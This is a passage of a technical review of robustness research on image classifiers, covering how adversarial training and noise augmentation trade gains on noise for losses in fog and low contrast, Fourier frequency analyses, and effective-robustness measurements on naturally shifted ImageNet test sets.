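Adversarial training did very well on the corruptions that resemble Gaussian noise. Averaged over the five severities, accuracy on shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, rose from 59.3% to 82.8%. It also rose from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur, and from 76.3% to 80.9% across the benchmark (without the Gaussian noise corruption). On fog, though, it fell from 90.4% to 72.7%, and on images with reduced contrast from 92.2% to 77.0%. The losses grow with severity:

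| Severity | Fog, standard network | Fog, adversarially trained | Low contrast, standard network | Low contrast, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 79.2% | 93.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 68.4% | 92.5% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 44.2% | 85.7% | 55.3% |

In the lightest fog, the adversarially trained network is 8 points behind, about the same as on unaltered images, so that gap may only reflect its lower accuracy in general. In the heaviest fog it is 32 points behind, which is more than its lower general accuracy can explain.

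Gaussian augmentation had the same side effect. With noise of up to σ = 0.1 in training, accuracy was 38.0% in the heaviest fog and 19.4% at the lowest contrast. Nobody had released an adversarially trained ImageNet network robust enough to be worth testing, so Ford and colleagues could try only Gaussian augmentation on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast.

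Those ImageNet figures come from images that Ford and colleagues corrupted in the computer's memory. The public version of ImageNet-C consists of JPEG files, and the compression adds faint artefacts. In fog of severity 3, the standard network scored 59.5% on the images in memory and 51.2% on the files, while the network trained on noise scored 53.8% and 51.3%. The harm from Gaussian augmentation in moderate fog therefore disappears on the public files, because compression hurt the standard network more. For the most severe Gaussian noise, the choice of format changed the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%. Anyone comparing ImageNet-C scores between papers needs to know which version each paper used.

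### Spatial frequency and the Fourier heat map

Ford and colleagues left the fog result unexplained. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation based on a corruption's spatial frequency, meaning how rapidly the change it makes varies across the image. A gradual darkening from left to right has a low frequency, while a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel has the highest frequency an image can hold. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, frequency and strength. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, which represent large shapes and shading, while fur, grain and sharp edges need high ones.

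To apply the same transform to corruptions, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted copy, transformed the difference, and averaged the strength at each frequency over many images. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so a larger share of it is high-frequency than in a photograph. Blur mostly removes or alters fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast are concentrated in the low frequencies. Halving the contrast, for example, halves every pixel's difference from the average brightness, so the change is a faint negative of the picture, with the same mix of mostly low frequencies.

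If adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, it should help against noise and do harm in fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity to one frequency at a time. They scaled a single wave pattern to a fixed Euclidean length and randomly added it to or subtracted it from each colour channel of a test image. They recorded the network's error rate over many images, then repeated the process for each of the other waves. They plotted the results as a Fourier heat map, a square grid in which each cell shows the error rate for one wave, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest towards the edges.

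On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 test images and waves with an ℓ2 norm of 4, eight times the usual radius. The heat map therefore covers changes far outside the norm ball, though these are not chosen to do the most harm. The standard network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both greatly reduced errors at the higher frequencies, but the low-error area at the centre of the map shrank. Yin and colleagues call this loss "subtle but distinct". It was clearer when they added random noise with a norm of 8, limited to the lowest frequencies. The standard network then had less than half the error rate of the other two, but it did far worse than both on high-frequency noise.

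These tests show that the change in frequency sensitivity and the loss in fog occur together. To see whether one could produce the other, Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, in front of a network and trained it without any noise or attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10-C accuracies averaged over the severities. (AutoAugment is a training method discussed further on.)

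| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
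| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The filter alone reproduces the pattern, with gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and low contrast. This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies is enough to hurt performance in fog. That reliance doesn't explain the full effect, since the filtered network lost 8 points in fog and the adversarially trained one lost 17.

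Low contrast may also cause errors for a simpler reason. A severe loss of contrast can shrink the difference between an object and its background to a few pixel levels. A network trained to give the same output when every pixel value changes by up to eight levels might not respond to differences that small at any frequency. But the filtered network had no such training and still lost 13 points on contrast, so frequency must matter to some extent.

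The loss on contrast also depends on which standard network is used as the baseline. The adversarially trained network scores 77.0% in both papers. Ford and colleagues' standard network scored 92.2%, a loss of 15 points, while Yin and colleagues' standard network, which has the same architecture, scored 82.3%, a loss of 5. The loss in fog is about 17 or 18 points with either baseline.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raised the average accuracy in the table by nearly 4 points. Many papers instead report the mean corruption error (mCE), which is the average ratio of a network's error rate on each corruption to that of a baseline network, multiplied by 100. With the standard network as the baseline, the adversarially trained network has an mCE of 108, slightly worse than the baseline's 100. Its error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4% in fog,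 a ratio of 2.7, and fell from 32.3% to 17.3% on shot noise, a ratio of 0.5. The two changes are similar in points, but the one in fog moves the mCE more than three times as much because the standard network made so few errors there.

### Why practice on low frequencies did not help

Training on low-frequency noise as well did not make the network more robust to fog. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise in which each wave has the same typical strength as in the fog corruption, and added it to the training images. In the heat map, the resulting network was less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but it was less accurate than the standard network at every severity of the fog corruption. Its accuracy was 90.9% in the lightest fog, compared with 96.1% for the standard network, and 46.3% in the heaviest, compared with 74.3%.

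Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to photographs having more of their useful information at low frequencies. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Networks could exceed 30% accuracy on what looked like blobs of colour, and 50% on fine detail that people could hardly see, so both ends of the spectrum contain useful information. But accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. A network can therefore learn to ignore high-frequency disturbances by ignoring high frequencies and still recognise most objects, whereas ignoring low frequencies would discard most of the picture.

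Fog noise also resembles fog only in the strength of its waves. Random numbers set each wave independently of the other waves and of the picture, so the waves don't form anything like a bank of haze, and the picture underneath doesn't fade. The heat map has the same limitation because it tests waves one at a time, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions in which many waves change together.

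In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on nearly all the corruptions at once and tested on one they had left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but accuracy on fog again barely improved, from 90.0% to 90.6%, even though the training set included low contrast and changes in brightness.

AutoAugment did better. It trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, chosen by an automatic search for their effect on standard accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations because the benchmark tests those directly. The network still reached 94.6% in fog and 95.3% at low contrast, with the highest average in the table and an mCE of 64. It was slightly worse than the standard network on pixelated images, and its heat map showed more errors at some frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore expect every new method to introduce weaknesses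 of its own.

Fog noise did not help in fog, but altering contrast, which is also a single low-frequency transformation, did. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) took a network trained with AugMix, another varied mixture of transformations, and continued its training on images with altered contrast. Errors in fog, frost and changed brightness fell, and the error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. The average error on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C fell only from 40.9% to 39.1%. Extra training with Gaussian noise and blur reduced it to 32.5% but raised the clean error to 13.2%.

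Altered contrast and fog noise are both low-frequency changes, but only training on altered contrast helped a network handle fog. This is probably because changing the contrast keeps the picture's layout and makes it fainter or stronger, much as thin fog does, while fog noise lays an unrelated pattern over it. Frequency is therefore quite useful for predicting which corruptions a noise-trained network will fail on, but a poor guide to what to train on instead.

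Saikia and colleagues then averaged the predictions of two networks, one specialised in high-frequency corruptions and one in low-frequency corruptions, and tested the pair on traffic photographs taken in actual bad weather. In fog, the classification error was 26.3% for a network with standard augmentation, 19.0% for a pair of identically trained networks with the best existing augmentation, and 17.7% for the specialised pair. The specialised pair had no advantage in fog when the task was to locate objects as well as name them. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, it beat the identically trained pair by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. Saikia and colleagues expected little improvement there because neither specialist had been trained to handle objects that are turned around.

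*Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) also reports better results in fog and at low contrast with a training method that restricts which frequencies a network uses.

### What later frequency studies found

Yin and colleagues also applied the Fourier transform to adversarial perturbations. PGD perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies when they targeted the standard network, but were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like photographs, when they targeted the adversarially trained one. This agrees with the heat maps, because attacks exploit the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports the same concentration in attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-20, a smaller CIFAR-10 network.

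The contrast seems to be weaker on larger images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares attacks on standard and robust versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. The standard transformer relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 network did. It differed from the robust version mainly in its reliance on middle frequencies.

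Architecture also matters, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They removed all frequencies above a cutoff from adversarial examples, then measured accuracy as they raised the cutoff. For standard convolutional networks, such as ResNets, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. For transformers, the damage came from the low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training moved the damage in convolutional networks towards low and middle frequencies, as Yin and colleagues would predict. But Chen and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of only two networks, both convolutional. If standard transformers are already vulnerable at lower frequencies, adversarial training might shift the damage less in them, and might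 reduce their accuracy in fog by a different amount.

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. The 40% peak is weak support for this, because the attacker in their experiment didn't know about the filter. Yin and colleagues had warned that an attacker who searches the low frequencies should easily find errors there, so they expected JPEG compression and similar defences to fail. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) supports their warning for models that answer questions about images. On a sample of 400, PGD attacks with a radius of 8/255 succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high frequencies.

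Provably robust networks also show the weakness at low frequencies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, it provably stays the same for every change within a certain ℓ2 distance, which is much smaller than the noise. On ImageNet, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 49% for changes of ℓ2 length up to about 0.5. The method turns Ford and colleagues' link between noise and small perturbations into a working defence, but it seems to have the same side effect. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) made Fourier heat maps for smoothed classifiers, recording the average guaranteed distance in each cell instead of the error rate. For all three training methods it tested, the distance was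 large at high frequencies and always below 0.3 at low and middle ones.

The shift towards low frequencies is well documented, but it is much less certain that this shift is what makes a network robust. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) examines L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights that also pushes networks towards low frequencies. The penalty helped on low-resolution images, but under Gaussian noise accuracy fell faster with it than without it. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter helped with noise, but on shot noise it gained only 7 points, compared with 15 for adversarial training. Training on noise or attacks must therefore teach a network something beyond ignoring fine detail.

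Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested more directly whether frequency reliance causes robustness. They studied networks that had become more robust after being trained to match recordings of human brain activity. Across these networks, robustness correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (0.87) and even more strongly with reliance on a middle band that people use to recognise objects (0.98). They then trained new networks on images in which they had scrambled everything outside a chosen band. Networks pushed towards the middle band became less robust, while those pushed towards low frequencies became slightly more robust, even though their frequency reliance shifted much more than it had in the networks trained on brain recordings.

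Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of better representations and not the main cause of robustness. They didn't study adversarially trained networks or test any network in fog, so their result doesn't rule out the explanation for the fog losses. It does make it less likely that robustness requires relying on low frequencies. If it doesn't, a training method might provide resistance to attacks without the weakness in fog.

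There is now evidence that relying on low frequencies also makes networks without adversarial training fail in fog. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained ordinary networks on images in which fine patterns matter more than shapes, such as tissue samples and textiles. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though the higher ones were more informative. Light fog reduced their accuracy by up to 70%, while light blur hardly affected it. A CIFAR-10 network, which used a wider range of frequencies, did nearly as well in light fog as on clean images.

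When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images, accuracy in fog improved by up to 40%. Some of that gain must come from filtering the test images, because this removes much of the fog. Yin and colleagues had seen a smaller effect on ImageNet, where a filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6%. On CIFAR-10, the equivalent filter slightly lowered accuracy in fog.

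Şirin and colleagues also tested their method on unaltered photographs of the same kinds of object in different settings, such as grass, rock or water. They trained on four settings and tested on a fifth. Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one case and 4% in another. They attribute these gains to networks otherwise using the smooth colours and shading of the background to identify the object.

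## Tests on naturally shifted photographs, 2020

Most of the 2019 tests used computer-altered copies of existing photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori, Dave and colleagues, tested whether robustness methods also help with photographs from new sources. It evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions, roughly 100 times as many as earlier comparisons.

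The collection includes 78 standard models, 86 models that use some method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. These published counts add up to 194, although the stated total is 204. The robustness methods include adversarial training, special augmentation and changes of architecture. Besides corruptions and PGD attacks, the tests cover ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, several sets of video frames, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R when it came out.

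### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues explain the measurement problem with two imaginary networks. Network A scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is the better choice for shifted images by one point, but it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5. Whatever produced A therefore seems to protect better against the shift itself, and B's lead may come entirely from its higher accuracy on ordinary images.

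To compare the two fairly, one has to know how an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would do. Taori and colleagues estimate this with a function β. They convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. They then fit a straight line through the standard models only and convert back. The effective robustness of a network f is its accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy that β predicts:

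$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose standard networks with 80% accuracy usually score 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% usually score 80%. Network A then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and network B has −4. A real example is EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained on 300 million extra images. Its standard accuracy is 88.3%, and β predicts that a network with that accuracy will drop 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It dropped 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

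A method can raise ρ and still be useless, because it might lower both accuracies and lower the standard one more. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns a network f into f′:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

The two measures are closely connected. If the original network f lies on the trend, its shifted accuracy equals β(acc₁(f)), and subtracting one definition from the other gives

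$$\rho(f') - \tau(f') = \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f'))$$

The right-hand side is the drop in accuracy on shifted images expected from the method's drop in standard accuracy alone. Effective robustness is how far accuracy on shifted images exceeds the level expected after that drop, and relative robustness is positive only if this gain is larger than the drop itself.

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published the peer reviews online. One reviewer points out that Taori and colleagues don't specify which network to use as f. For adversarial training, the obvious choice is the same architecture with ordinary training, but a new architecture has no such counterpart. The reviews also include the objection that a straight line through logits may not suit every future test set. Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines for ImageNet-A.

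### New photographs of familiar objects

Standard accuracy closely predicted accuracy on new photographs. Among standard models, it explained practically all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Networks that used robustness methods mostly lay on or near the same trend. The table gives Taori and colleagues' figures for several versions of ResNet-50. The attack column averages accuracy under four PGD attacks at small radii (up to 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2), a much easier test than the ones behind leaderboard scores.

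| Version of ResNet-50 | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Average accuracy on corruptions | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | −0.8 | 41.6% | 21.2% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 | 32.4% | about 60% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 | 23.9% | 47.0% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 73.0% | +0.2 | 45.6% | 43.9% |
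| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | −0.1 | 58.3% | 33.7% |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | +1.4 | 39.4% | 19.3% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | +0.6 | 47.9% | 23.0% |

(DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through an image-to-image network with altered weights. Stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of some other picture.)

Adversarial training at 4/255 nearly tripled accuracy under attack, but its effective robustness on new photographs was half a point, which could be chance. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of around 65% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. Effective robustness at 8/255 was larger, at 1.4 points, but it relies on extrapolating the trend, because that network's accuracy is 47.9% and the least accurate standard model in the published list, AlexNet, reaches 56.5%. Both adversarially trained networks are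 far less accurate on new photographs than the standard ResNet-50.

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corruptions in the 2019 CIFAR-10 results, but on ImageNet it lowered the average by 9 points at 4/255 and by nearly 18 at 8/255 (corruption column). Standard accuracy also fell further on ImageNet, by 14 points at 4/255 compared with 9 on CIFAR-10, and the gains on noise-like corruptions did not offset this loss. Taori and colleagues also found the drop in accuracy at low contrast that Yin and colleagues had described.

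Across all networks other than standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to gradient attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For corruptions it was 0.24. These correlations are low partly because almost every network in the collection lies within about 2 points of the ImageNetV2 trend, which leaves little variation to predict. The small size of the effects is better evidence than the correlations. Networks that differed greatly under attack hardly differed on new photographs once Taori and colleagues adjusted for standard accuracy.

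The correlation depends on both the natural shift and the corruption. The next table lists correlations between effective robustness on computer-altered images (rows) and on natural shifts (columns). The table is taken from a full list, where the figure for attacks and ImageNetV2 is −0.04 instead of −0.05.

| | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Neighbouring frames, YTBB-Robust |
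|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks, average | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Corruptions, average | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.64 | −0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Brightness is the best single predictor for new photographs, but training a ResNet-50 on altered brightness hardly helped with them. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.3, compared with −0.4 for the standard model.

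Training on larger and more varied data, which later work took much further, was the only approach that gave gains on several natural shifts. The gains in these tests were small. The largest was 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, and one network trained on 300 million images scored −0.2. More of the same data did not improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets fell together along the trend.

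One reviewer thought ImageNetV2 was a poor main example because Engstrom and colleagues had traced most of its accuracy drop to subtle effects of how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set. The reviewer softened this criticism after learning that people do about equally well on the original and rebuilt sets, which means the drop still reflects a weakness of the networks. The reviewer would have put ObjectNet first, but the robustness methods gave no consistent gain there either. Unfamiliar backgrounds cause part of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet.

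ImageNet-A behaves differently because it contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Standard networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of standard accuracy comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Robustness methods again made little difference.

### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training did much better on a natural shift that resembles a small perturbation. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust (YouTube-BoundingBoxes), a network classifies one frame of a video, the anchor frame, and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judged similar. A single mistake counts as a failure on the whole group. The accuracy on anchor frames is acc₁, and the accuracy on the worst frame of each group is acc₂. As in an adversarial attack, acc₂ depends on the worst of many small changes, but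 these changes occur naturally in the video and are not designed to fool the network.

Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, but Taori and colleagues calculated it only for versions of ResNet-50. Those versions had an average effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points.

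If the standard ResNet-50 lies on the trend, the difference between the two measures is the loss in worst-frame accuracy expected from these networks' lower accuracy on anchor frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the expected loss was 4.3 − (−8.5) = 12.8 points, and the networks avoided about a third of it. On YTBB-Robust, it was only about 4.6 points, and they avoided most of it. Adversarial training therefore makes predictions more stable from frame to frame, but the standard network still gives more correct labels on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

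The correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 in the table support the same conclusion, and the negative correlations for fog are consistent with the 2019 findings. Networks that are robust to changes from frame to frame tend to do badly in fog, as adversarially trained networks do.

An earlier study by Gu and colleagues had found a correlation of nearly 0.95 between stability in video and robustness to colour changes. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after allowing for standard accuracy, which raises both scores. In their direct test, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, while the standard network lost 12. But from a video's anchor frame to its worst frame, the first network lost 18 points and the standard network lost 19.

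Because the anchor frames come from a different source than ImageNet, they also form a separate test, with no worst case involved. On the YTBB anchor frames, training on JPEG-compressed images raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an effective robustness of up to 6.4 points there but mostly no relative robustness. Compression in online videos might explain the gain from JPEG training, but Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. They found nothing similar on the other sets of new photographs, where standard accuracy also predicts performance more reliably than it does on the anchor frames (r² = 0.83 for the anchor frames).

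### Paintings, sketches and reliance on shape

The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and embroideries. One network trained with PGD and with layers that smooth its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Given its lower standard accuracy, it should have scored about 17 points below the network without adversarial training, but it scored 5.7 points above it, which is its relative robustness. All three networks that Xie and colleagues had trained against attacks were well above the trend on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. One of the three is named "baseline" in the list of models and presumably lacks the smoothing layers, so those layers probably don't explain the whole gain.

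AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples as additional training images, reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any network trained without extra data. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points, less than the best DeepAugment network's 11.2, but it used an architecture with higher standard accuracy. AdvProp avoids the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. On ImageNetV2, though, it raised the effective robustness of the five larger EfficientNets by at most 0.6 points and lowered that of two smaller ones, compared with the same networks trained without it.

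Reliance on shape might explain why renditions are an exception. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet identify objects mainly by texture, such as fur or bark, and Zhang and Zhu (2019) reported that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. An embroidered frog keeps the outline of a frog but not the texture of its skin. A network that relies on outlines should therefore do better on renditions but gain little on ImageNetV2, where objects keep their normal texture, which is the pattern Taori and colleagues found.

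The networks trained on stylised images allow a partial check. Repainting scrambles an object's texture but leaves its outline mostly intact, so a network trained only on such images has to use shape. In the first table, this network had an effective robustness of 1.4 points on ImageNetV2 but lost 16 points of standard accuracy. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data reduced its effective robustness to 0.6 points, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs alone reduced it to zero. Shape training therefore shows the same small benefit on ordinary photographs as adversarial training, with a similar loss of standard accuracy. But the stylised network scored 19.3% under attack, slightly below the standard network, so even if adversarial training makes networks use shape, training them to use shape does not make them resistant to attacks.

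Other results suggest that shape is not a complete explanation. Across networks of all types, robustness to attacks correlated only weakly (0.30) with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, so a network that resists attacks may still fail to recognise paintings. DeepAugment with AugMix improved a ResNet-50 by 10.2 points on ImageNet-R without adversarial training. Among networks using such methods, robustness to corruptions correlated strongly (0.76) with robustness on ImageNet-R.

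Relying on low frequencies, which carry large shapes, would also help with renditions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary reliance on shape and on frequency independently in adversarially trained networks, then test the networks on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues leave the reason for the gain to future work. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, conclude that robustness is not a single quantity and call for testing on more datasets.

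### Why so many networks fall on one line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same trend across a much larger range of data and models, evaluating more than 3,000 trained models, from convolutional networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. Instead of logits they used the very similar function Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On that scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2, 99.7% on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data only moved a model along the line.

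A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the d inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation σ around yμ, where μ is a list of d averages. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ, adds them up and takes the sign. Its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}$$

Now the data shift. The averages change from μ to αμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation changes from σ to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

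$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{b}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. The last fraction measures how closely the weights line up with the direction of the shift. Two unrelated directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular when d is large, so this fraction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 with 100,000 inputs. Because it is so small, all classifiers end up close to the line.

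This may explain why adversarial training gains so little on new photographs. The shift determines the slope, and training can change only the weights. The term that depends on the weights is already close to zero, so almost the only way left to improve is to raise standard accuracy, which adversarial training lowers. This is an analogy, since real photographs don't follow bell curves and networks are not linear, but Miller and colleagues found in simulations that nonlinear classifiers follow the same line in this model.

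### Why attacks do not follow it

The argument fails when the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models can choose Δ so that models with similar standard accuracy have very different accuracies after the shift.

In a variant of the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each input has noise with a standard deviation of 1. One strong input has an average of 2, and 10,000 weak inputs each have an average of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong input and one that adds up the weak inputs both have a standard accuracy of 97.7%. If every input shifts by 0.04 up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel in the sum, and both classifiers still score around 97 or 98%.

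If an attacker chooses the directions instead, the classifier that uses the strong input still scores 97.5%, but the one that adds up the weak inputs scores 2.3%. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy under the random shift almost exactly but did not predict accuracy under attack. For the same reason, a network's accuracy under attack can improve greatly while its accuracy on ImageNetV2 stays the same. People who take new photographs don't know the network's weights, so their pictures rarely change in the direction that harms it most.

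### Noise, fog and the limits of the trend

Some shifts without an attacker produce only a weak linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, a straight line explained only 44% of the variation. Miller and colleagues attribute this to how the noise varies across pixels. Pixel values in photographs vary together, mostly in smooth patterns, while Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the line explained 93%. In their simple model, some training methods handle Gaussian noise added to unevenly spread data better than others, and a penalty on large weights produces effective robustness. A training method can therefore improve robustness to noise, as adversarial training does.

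Accuracy in fog, by contrast, closely follows a linear trend with standard accuracy (R² = 0.990). On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the average fog accuracies that Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 are below standard accuracy by 0.51 for the standard network, 0.52 for the low-pass filtered one and 0.54 for the adversarially trained one. If the fog trend has a slope near 1, all three networks lie close to it, and the adversarially trained network's 17-point deficit in fog is roughly what one would expect of any network with a standard accuracy of 87%. A larger gap remains in the heaviest fog, and the network trained on Gaussian noise dropped by 0.95, far more than the other three. But lower standard accuracy may account for more of the average loss in fog than the frequency explanation implies.

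Among natural shifts, Miller and colleagues found the clearest exception to the linear trend between familiar and shifted accuracy in medical images. In Camelyon17, networks look for tumours in tissue samples, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The trend was also weak (R² = 0.536) for networks trained from scratch to identify animals in camera-trap photographs and tested on photographs from new locations.

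In those cases standard accuracy is a poor guide. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher standard accuracy can also do harm. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning the familiar and the shifted data.) They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within most of the ten networks, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did slightly worse on the new one. The pattern became obvious when they used a training method that pushes the retrained layers to rely on different features.

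Earlier studies could easily have missed this decline. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions with ordinary training and ten passes, and put all ten networks in one chart. The chart showed a vertical band of networks with similar standard accuracy but very different accuracy on the new hospital. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which reported no trade-offs, had found a similar band. Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets.

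Their evidence is stronger against the trend as a general rule than against the trend on ImageNet. With ordinary training, the decline on Camelyon17 covers only a narrow range of accuracies, and they needed a special method to widen it. They don't show that the close fit on ImageNetV2 results from Miller and colleagues' choice of models, though that fit could in principle hide small trade-offs between versions of one network.

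Teney and colleagues attribute the inverse patterns to features that help on the training data but are misleading after the shift. Suppose one kind of object usually appears on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the new ones. A network that relies on the grass has higher standard accuracy but lower shifted accuracy, so a method that made it ignore the grass would lower the first and raise the second. Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, but it doesn't discourage reliance on the grass, because its small perturbations can't erase grass from a photograph.
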